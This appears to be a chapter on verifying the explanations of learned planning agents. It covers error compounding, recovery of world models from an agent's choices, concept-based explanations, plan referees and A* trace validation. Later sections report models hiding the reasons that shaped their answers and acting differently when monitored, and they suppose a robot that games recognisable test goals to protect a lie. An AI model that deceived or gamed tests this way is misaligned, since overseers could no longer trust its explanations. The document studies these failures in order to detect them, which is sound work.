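| Steps in the plan | 99% accurate per step | 99.9% accurate per step |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 97.0% | 99.7% |
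| 10 | 90.4% | 99.0% |
| 50 | 60.5% | 95.1% |
| 100 | 36.6% | 90.5% |

A network that predicts single steps with 99% accuracy makes at least one mistake in about 40% of 50-step plans. Its prediction that a plan of this length will work is therefore much weaker evidence than VAL's approval of the same plan in an accurate domain model.

The same arithmetic makes lies harder to identify. Suppose one agent in ten lies about its plan, and every lie leads to a mismatch between the agent's prediction and what happens. Honest agents also produce mismatches in about 40% of 50-step plans, so only about 22% of all mismatches would come from liars. A dishonest agent could also blame any mismatch on its network.

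Real errors are unlikely to be independent. After one wrong prediction, the network starts the next step from a situation that does not exist, which can lead to further errors. But errors may also cluster in unfamiliar places, so a long plan through familiar rooms could be predicted more accurately than the table suggests.

A single such error can invalidate a proof of optimality. To verify a lower-bound certificate, the checker must go through every possible move, but a neural network has no written list of moves with preconditions and effects, and its input may be any camera image. The search for an optimal plan also tends to select plans that rely on the network's mistakes. If the network wrongly predicts that the robot can drive through the wall from the pump room to the pool, E-U-P will look like the best plan.

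### When further training changes the model

A robot with a PDDL file can also change its model, but comparing the old and new files shows exactly which entries changed. Further training can adjust millions of numbers in a neural network at once, and a hash shows only that the network is different, not whether it now makes different predictions about door d.

Further training can make old explanations hard to check. Suppose a robot explains a detour on Monday and trains overnight. An auditor who tests the explanation against Tuesday's network might find a contradiction even though the explanation was accurate when the robot gave it. To replay Monday's decision, the auditor needs the exact network from Monday, along with its inputs, software and random seed.

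The classifiers may also need replacing. If a classifier detects doors from the network's internal numbers, and training changes how those numbers represent doors, the accuracy measured before the change no longer applies.

### When there is only a policy

Suppose a robot has learned from thousands of trips to go from the engine room to the pump room whenever its destination is the pool. It may take the shortest route without comparing it with any other, even if it says "I went this way because p1 and p2 are blocked", which implies that it compared routes.

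The truth test has nothing to compare this explanation with. Zhu notes that a policy can contain a model of the world implicitly, so the network may contain information about the passages. But it has no separate component whose predictions a checker could treat as M_A.

Plan validation fails because the learned policy produces one action at a time rather than a complete plan. A checker could run the policy in a simulator, record its actions and validate the resulting sequence, but the simulator's builders would have to supply the actions' preconditions and effects. An optimality proof would also depend on the simulator, so it wouldn't explain why the policy chose the route.

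The checker can also ask fewer kinds of questions. A policy doesn't predict outcomes, so it can't be used to answer plan-outcome queries, only questions about what the agent would do in a given situation. An agent based on a language model can answer a plan-outcome query in words, but that answer is just another output of the network and may not describe the process that chose the action.

Replay works better, because the same network with the same input and random seed should choose the same action. Testing whether the rubble mattered is harder than in PDDL, where the checker only has to add the fact that p1 is clear. With a camera image, the checker has to remove the rubble without changing anything else that might affect the policy, such as lighting. If the robot then changes its route, the edited part of the image affected the choice, but this doesn't prove that the network represented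 the rubble as a blocked passage.

### What "ground truth" means for a learned agent

A handwritten M_A can serve as the standard for candour and, if nothing else influenced the planner, can also help explain the choice. For a learned agent, "ground truth" can mean what the agent's model contains, what is true in the world, or what caused the choice, and each of these can differ from the others. For example, a robot's policy might have been trained only on trips made while the corridor was closed. If the passages are still blocked, "p1 and p2 are blocked" is true of the building. But the robot might take the detour even if both passages were clear, in which case the rubble does not cause its choice. The policy also has no separate model against which to check the statement.

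A neural predictive model may wrongly predict that p1 is blocked, and the robot may avoid p1 because of that prediction. If the robot then explains that p1 is blocked, its explanation matches the model and gives the real reason for the choice, but it is false. A checker who inspected only the building would wrongly conclude that the robot was lying.

When a language model writes the PDDL, the file also has to be checked against what the user asked for. In the alarm example, the file could be right about every door and passage and still contain the wrong goal.

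### Handwritten models are also wrong

The handwritten models in the earlier examples could also be wrong. The robot's map could be out of date, and the domain model for the Mars Express planner lacked a rule that the solver's code enforced. A network trained on a robot's own trips might be more accurate than a handwritten model. For example, it might predict that the wheels slip on a wet floor, an effect no engineer had thought to include.

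Planetarium contains a human error of this kind. Its creators wrote sentence templates by hand, and a program filled them in to produce the English descriptions. Vaccarino and colleagues found that half of the 6,172 floor-painting descriptions gave the robot's position as "at tile robot1", which is the robot's own name. The same descriptions reversed every statement about which tile was above or to the right of another. Programs produced the descriptions and scored the answers, so nobody had to read them. The four language models in the study failed all 58 of these problems in the sample, often because they translated the faulty text faithfully. After the researchers corrected the descriptions, Sonnet's overall score rose by 16.3 points, to about 96%.

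Handwritten models were never guaranteed to be true, so learning doesn't take that guarantee away. But a neural network or a policy lacks entries that people can read and rules that give an exact answer at every step. PDDL from a language model has both. These properties also make mistakes easier to correct. Once Vaccarino and colleagues found the faulty sentences, they could repair all 3,086 descriptions with two rules. If a neural network had learned the same grid the wrong way round, it would have had no sentence to correct.

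## What can still be checked when the model is learned?

A neural network's choices can show what it has learned, even though it has no list of entries for a checker to read. Someone who would rather bet on a train being late than on time probably expects it to be late, whatever they say. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that a checker can use such choices to work out how an agent's surroundings behave, as long as the agent is good enough at long tasks.

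### Recovering a model from choices

The theorem covers tasks in which an action can have more than one outcome. P is the probability that taking action a in state s leads to state s′. A complete set of these probabilities is a transition model, which serves the same purpose as preconditions and effects in PDDL.

The task must have a finite number of states, at least two actions, and probabilities that stay the same over time. The agent must see the whole state and be able to get from any state to any other. The building doesn't meet this last condition because a robot that enters the corridor can't get out, so we assume here that every open way works in both directions.

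A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching the engine room and then opening door d, or a choice between several such sequences. Its depth is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. An agent has a failure rate of at most δ if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. The definition doesn't depend on how the agent works inside, so it can apply to a policy with no separate model of the task.

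Suppose door d sticks and opens on only 70% of attempts. A checker who doesn't know this can find out from the robot's policy:

1. The checker gives the robot a goal with two options. In both, the robot tries the door ten times and returns to its starting point after each attempt. Option A succeeds if the door opens at most r times, and option B if it opens more than r times.
2. Each option begins with a different action, so the robot's first move shows which one it has chosen.
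3. The checker repeats this for r = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and notes where the robot switches from B to A.

This door has about a 35% chance of opening at most six times in ten, and about a 62% chance of opening at most seven times. A competent robot therefore chooses B up to r = 6 and A from r = 7. The switch comes at the median number of openings, so the checker estimates the door opens about seven times in ten. This procedure uses only what the robot would do, so it works even though a policy can't answer a plan-outcome query.

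Richens and colleagues proved that the estimate P̂ satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The error shrinks as the goals get longer, so even an agent that often fails must have learned an accurate model if it has some success with very long goals. Rare outcomes are an exception. If a passage collapses on one trip in ten thousand, an agent can do well without learning about the danger, and then the checker can't recover it.

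The method recovers nothing from an agent that is competent only at one-step goals. If the goal is to be in the corridor after one move, the robot will try door d whether the door opens every time or one time in a hundred, because no other action leads there. Richens and colleagues proved that no procedure can recover anything from such an agent's choices alone.

They also tested agents that break the theorem's assumptions, training them on records of random wandering in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about any of them. The recovered models still had a low average error, which fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle longer goals. This is encouraging, but a robot with a camera faces far more than 20 states.

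### From the environment's behaviour to the agent's model

The theorem recovers how the environment behaves, which can differ from what the agent believes. If the robot is wrong about p1, it will do badly at goals that involve p1, so the guarantee will fail for the belief the checker wants to examine.

Richens and colleagues describe a variant for this purpose, in which the checker assumes that the agent chooses nearly as well as possible according to its own model, however wrong that model is. The same procedure then recovers the agent's model with the same error bound. The recovered model is the closest available substitute for M_A, but the method assumes that the agent's choices follow a model, which is part of the explanation being checked.

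With a recovered model, the checker tests whether an explanation is true by comparing numbers instead of looking up entries. In *Model-Free Model Reconciliation*, Sreedharan and colleagues allow explanations such as "the robot slips 25% of the time in these places". The error bound on a recovered probability depends on the true probability P, which the checker doesn't know. But P(1 − P) is never more than ¼, so for an agent with δ = 0.1 on goals up to depth 250, the error is always below 0.05. If the recovered probability of slipping is 0.28, a claim of 25% passes and a claim of 50% fails. "Door d does not exist" means that the robot's chance of getting through is zero, so that claim fails if the estimate is 0.7.

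The result still doesn't show why the robot took the detour. Richens and colleagues note that they prove only that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan. The robot's policy could encode the rubble accurately even if the robot avoids the corridor because of a standing instruction.

### Certifying one transition at a time

The theorem assumes that the agent's failure rate stays within one limit for every goal up to a given depth. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that this assumption eventually fails for any imperfect agent that chooses actions based only on its goal and current state. For any limit below 100%, the agent will exceed it on some long enough goal.

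Agents tend to be good at some parts of a task and bad at others, so Lu and colleagues certify individual transitions. They use goals whose best possible chance of success depends on only one transition, such as getting through door d. The agent chooses between making the transition exactly r times and exactly r + 1 times, and each choice narrows the range in which P can lie. The transition earns a certificate if the final range contains the true value. For a certified transition and δ below 0.5,

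|P̂ − P| ≤ 1 / (2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P) / (1 − 2δ).

For the door that opens 70% of the time, the two formulas give these limits on the error:

| Failure rate δ | Goal depth n | Limit from the general theorem | Limit for a certified transition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10 | 0.217 | 0.049 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.065 | 0.007 |
| 0.10 | 10 | 0.228 | 0.083 |
| 0.10 | 100 | 0.069 | 0.032 |
| 0.10 | 1,000 | 0.022 | 0.027 |

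The new limit is much tighter for short goals. However, part of it depends only on δ and P and doesn't shrink with n, so the general theorem gives a slightly better limit in the last row.

To issue a certificate, the checker needs the true value of P or a good estimate from a simulator or logged data. The certificate therefore can't be used to find out how often the door opens, because the checker must already know that. But it can help distinguish a lie from an honest mistake. Suppose a robot with a learned model claims that door d doesn't exist. The robot may have failed to learn about the door, but that is much less plausible if its choices earn a certificate for the door. Even then, the component that writes the explanations may not have access to what the policy has learned.

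The lack of a certificate doesn't show whether the robot's model is accurate, because an agent can do badly through poor planning as well as a poor model. Lu and colleagues therefore make no claim about uncertified transitions. They also proved that if an agent does badly on a set of goals, someone can construct a false model in which the same behaviour looks competent. A developer could present such a model as the robot's own, as in the persuasion process.

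In a maze with 625 states, Lu and colleagues placed a key and a door at certified transitions, and a pen and paper at uncertified ones. The agent consistently took near-optimal routes to fetch the key and unlock the door. When its task was to write on the paper, it moved erratically and often got stuck in loops. Certificates can therefore be useful even when nobody has asked for an explanation, because they can show where an agent's long plans are likely to work.

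### Approximate explanations with a stated confidence

Testing a single explanation may not require a whole transition model. *Bridging the Gap*, by Sreedharan and colleagues, presents a program that explains one failed foil at a time, in concepts the user has supplied, and attaches a probability to each explanation.

A simplified version of the calculation shows where the probability comes from. Suppose a concept is equally likely to be a precondition or not, its classifier makes no mistakes, and it is present in a fraction q of all situations. If the program samples k situations in which the action works and finds the concept in all of them, its confidence that the concept is a precondition is

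1 / (1 + qᵏ).

For k = 10, this is 99.9% if the concept is present in half of all situations, but only 52.5% if it is present in 99% of them.

The formula assumes that a concept with no effect on the action is no more common when the action works than at other times. This is false in the corridor example if the crew that clears p1 always switches the lights on and nobody else does. The program's confidence that the robot needs the lights will then rise toward 100%, although they make no difference.

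The program samples by random walks that start from the plan or the foil and stop after a limited number of steps. Its explanations therefore apply to nearby situations and may be wrong elsewhere. A checker with access to the agent's predictive model can draw a much larger sample and see how many explanations still hold. If the program's stated probabilities are accurate, about nine in ten of the explanations to which it assigns 90% confidence should be right.

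The program can also explain why a workable foil costs too much. In the modified version of Montezuma's Revenge, it can report that attacking with a skull on the left costs at least 500. It estimates this minimum from the lowest cost in its samples, so the figure may be too high if the samples missed a cheaper case. Finding one such case would refute the claim.

### What users made of the explanations

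Sreedharan and colleagues tested whether people found these explanations useful. In 19 of 20 responses, people preferred an explanation that named a missing precondition to a shorter message that only identified the failed action. In 16 of 20 responses about cost explanations, people preferred the version that named the relevant concepts.

In another experiment, people played a version of Sokoban in which they had to turn on a switch before they could push a box. When they tried an action that wasn't allowed, one group saw the missing precondition and the other saw a saliency map, a picture that highlights the parts of the screen an AI system would focus on.

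| Explanation | Participants | Average time to finish | Average number of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing precondition | 23 | 44 seconds | 36 |
| Saliency map | 25 | 134 seconds | 53 |

The highlighted area always included the switch, so the words seem to have helped people understand what to do with it. All the participants were students. The explanations were correct, so the experiment shows that people can learn from a true precondition, but not that they would notice a false one.

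### Why a good approximation may not be the agent's reason

Sreedharan and colleagues explicitly take no position on how an AI system reaches its decisions. Their program explains why the user's foil fails in the agent's model, though the agent may never have considered that foil. A robot that has learned always to go by the pump room might take that route even if p1 were clear. The program could still assign 99.9% confidence to the claim that p1 must be clear for the robot to get through, because this figure applies to the precondition, not to the robot's reason for choosing the route.

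The program can also give only reasons that someone has put into its vocabulary. Sreedharan and colleagues warn that this could reinforce users' existing beliefs. If a user suspects rubble and lists "p1 is clear" as a concept, the program can confirm the suspicion. But it can't report an instruction to avoid the corridor unless the list includes a concept for instructions. The program names only one missing precondition, even if several are missing, because people prefer short explanations.

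### A handwritten model as referee

Another approach leaves the learned planner unexplained and checks every plan it produces. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, proposed this for language models:

1. The language model proposes a plan.
2. A set of outside programs, called critics, checks it. One might be VAL with a handwritten domain model, while others might check a budget or a timetable.
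3. If a critic objects, a controller combines the objections into a new prompt, and the language model tries again.
4. The system accepts a plan only when every critic responsible for correctness has approved it.

Language models can serve as critics of style, but only the critics of correctness provide a guarantee. Any plan that VAL approves is valid in VAL's copy of the domain model, however the language model produced it. However, the language model may never propose a plan that passes.

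With feedback from VAL for up to 15 rounds, GPT-4-era language models solved 82% of block-stacking problems and 70% of transport problems, but only about 10% of block-stacking problems with disguised names. Kambhampati and colleagues took the weak results of unaided language models as evidence that these models can't plan at all. More recent results from Corrêa and colleagues contradict that claim, but plans still need an external check. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed about a third of the tasks that Corrêa and colleagues set, and a checker was needed to separate its valid plans from its failures.

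VAL's results are only as reliable as the domain model it uses. Kambhampati and colleagues suggest that a language model draft the domain model, that a human expert review it once for each domain, and that the user help complete the description of each problem. If the draft leaves out the alarm in the fan room and the expert doesn't notice, VAL will accept the detour. The 2026 systems that use a planner's error messages to repair PDDL files have the same weakness.

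Kambhampati and colleagues compare the critics' approval to the "no objection" certificates used in NASA mission planning, where each reviewer clears the plan only from their own point of view. In the building example, a critic could object to any plan that sets off the alarm, so a user who cares about the alarm wouldn't have to rely on the robot to mention it.

Like any validator, a referee can't normally show why the language model chose a plan. Even if p1 and p2 are blocked in the referee's domain model, the language model may have copied a familiar route or followed an instruction in its prompt.

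The plans that the referee rejected can provide some evidence of why the language model chose its final plan. Suppose the model first proposed E-C-P, VAL rejected it because "clear p1" was missing, and the model then proposed the detour. The checker can repeat the second attempt several times with and without VAL's objection. If the model keeps the corridor route without the objection, the blocked passage probably caused the change. If the model's first proposal was already the detour, the log contains no evidence of this kind.

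### Checking written reasoning step by step

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text looks like a record of how they chose the answer. Reasoning in ordinary prose is hard to check because there is no exact standard for a correct step. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Beyond Semantics* by training small language models to write their reasoning in the form of an A* search.

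The models had to find a path through a maze on a 30 × 30 grid. Each training example contained a maze, a trace of A* solving it, and the resulting path. A trace lists the squares A* adds to its list of places to explore and the squares it has finished with, along with each square's cost so far and estimated cost remaining.

The researchers' validator replays each trace on the maze. It rejects a trace that enters a wall, jumps to a square that isn't adjacent, marks as finished a square that was never on the list, or leads to a different path from the one the model gives. A single error makes the whole trace invalid.

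The researchers also trained models on swapped traces, pairing each maze with its own correct path but the search from a different maze. The table shows how models did on new mazes of the same kind as the training mazes.

| Type of maze | Traces in training | Correct paths | Valid traces among correct paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| No loops | From the same maze | 79.9% | 97.7% |
| No loops | From a different maze | 83.3% | 0% |
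| Randomly placed walls | From the same maze | 56.2% | 81.1% |
| Randomly placed walls | From a different maze | 89.1% | 0% |

A path counted as correct if it reached the goal legally, even if it wasn't the shortest. Models that learned from matching traces usually produced valid traces on familiar kinds of maze, so the link between trace and answer is at least partly real. The link was weaker in a separate experiment with mazes that needed longer searches than any in the training data, where only 51.8% of the correct paths came with a valid trace.

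The swapped traces raise more doubt. They described the wrong maze, yet models trained on them found correct paths more often than models trained on matching traces. The swapped traces still helped, since a model trained on the loop-free mazes without traces found only 10% of the paths. One possible explanation, from *State over Tokens* (2025), is that the text carries the state of a computation from one step to the next in a way that doesn't match what the words mean to a reader.

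Further training can weaken the link between correct paths and valid traces. Valmeekam and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward correct paths. For the model with matching traces and randomly placed walls, the share of correct paths rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of those paths with valid traces fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. With the loop-free mazes, nearly all the traces stayed valid.

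These models had about 380 million parameters and learned only about mazes, so the percentages don't apply to large language models. But the researchers found a largely similar pattern when they fine-tuned an existing model with 8 billion parameters.

An invalid trace refutes the claim that the text records a correct search, but a valid trace is weaker evidence. If a robot's trace records a search that reaches the corridor, finds both passages blocked and then goes via the pump room, it agrees with the robot's explanation, but the network might have chosen the same route with a different trace. The checker may not have the trace, because some production models show users only a summary, as *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) points out.

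### Whether models admit what shaped their answers

A checker can test whether a piece of reasoning matters by changing it and seeing whether the answer changes. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, did this with three language models and 50 requests for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Each list had an expected item (Einstein, for the scientists), which the models included more than 99% of the time.

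The researchers then added a reason for omitting the item to the model's reasoning. The reason could be extreme, such as hatred of humans, or plausible, such as the claim that pseudoscientific groups had misused Einstein's name. After the model continued from the inserted text and gave its list, the researchers asked why the item was missing.

| Model | Item still listed, extreme reason | Item still listed, plausible reason | Admitted extreme reason | Admitted plausible reason |
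|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26.4% | 43.6% | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 8.1% | 7.1% | 17.9% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.8% | 13.9% | 1.0% | 14.2% |

The inserted text clearly changed the answers, but the models usually gave another reason, such as wanting to include a range of scientific fields. The admission rates are probably somewhat too low. Hao and colleagues report asking the follow-up question for all 30,000 samples with inserted text, including those in which the model had ignored the text and had nothing to admit. They also counted an admission only if the model restated the reason and accepted it as its own. Neither point comes close to explaining the figures for extreme reasons.

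Hao and colleagues also found that Qwen3-8B's internal activity as it gave these explanations correlated with patterns linked to sycophancy (up to 0.56) and dishonesty (up to 0.41). These correlations, measured in one small model, are too weak to serve as a lie detector.

The same approach would work for a robot that reasons in text. Suppose its reasoning includes the sentence "the operator wants the fan room inspected", but it tells the user that it took the detour because of the rubble. If the log contains the reasoning, the checker can see the mismatch without questioning the robot. The checker can then delete the sentence, let the robot continue from that point, and see whether the route changes. This test gives better evidence than the robot's own account, but it can't uncover an influence that never appeared in the text.

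### Agents that act differently in tests

Any test that draws conclusions from an agent's behaviour relies on the agent acting the same way when it isn't being tested. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that AI models sometimes behave differently when they are monitored, according to the Chinese news report *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026).

A robot could easily recognise the goals used to recover a transition model, because no ordinary user asks a robot to open a door exactly six or exactly seven times in ten attempts. It could then protect a lie about door d by making every choice as if the door never opened. The checker would recover a model without the door, which would match the robot's explanation.

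The robot would get no certificate in this case, because its choices wouldn't fit the true probability. But a robot that had never learned about the door could get the same result, so the dishonest robot could still claim ignorance.

A referee that checks every plan before the robot carries it out avoids this problem, because no plan goes untested. A validator that checks every logged trace has the same advantage. For the other methods, the checker can compare the robot's choices during tests with its logs from ordinary work. If the robot acts in tests as if door d never opens, but its logs show that it went through the door on a delivery the week before, the test results don't describe the policy it uses at work.
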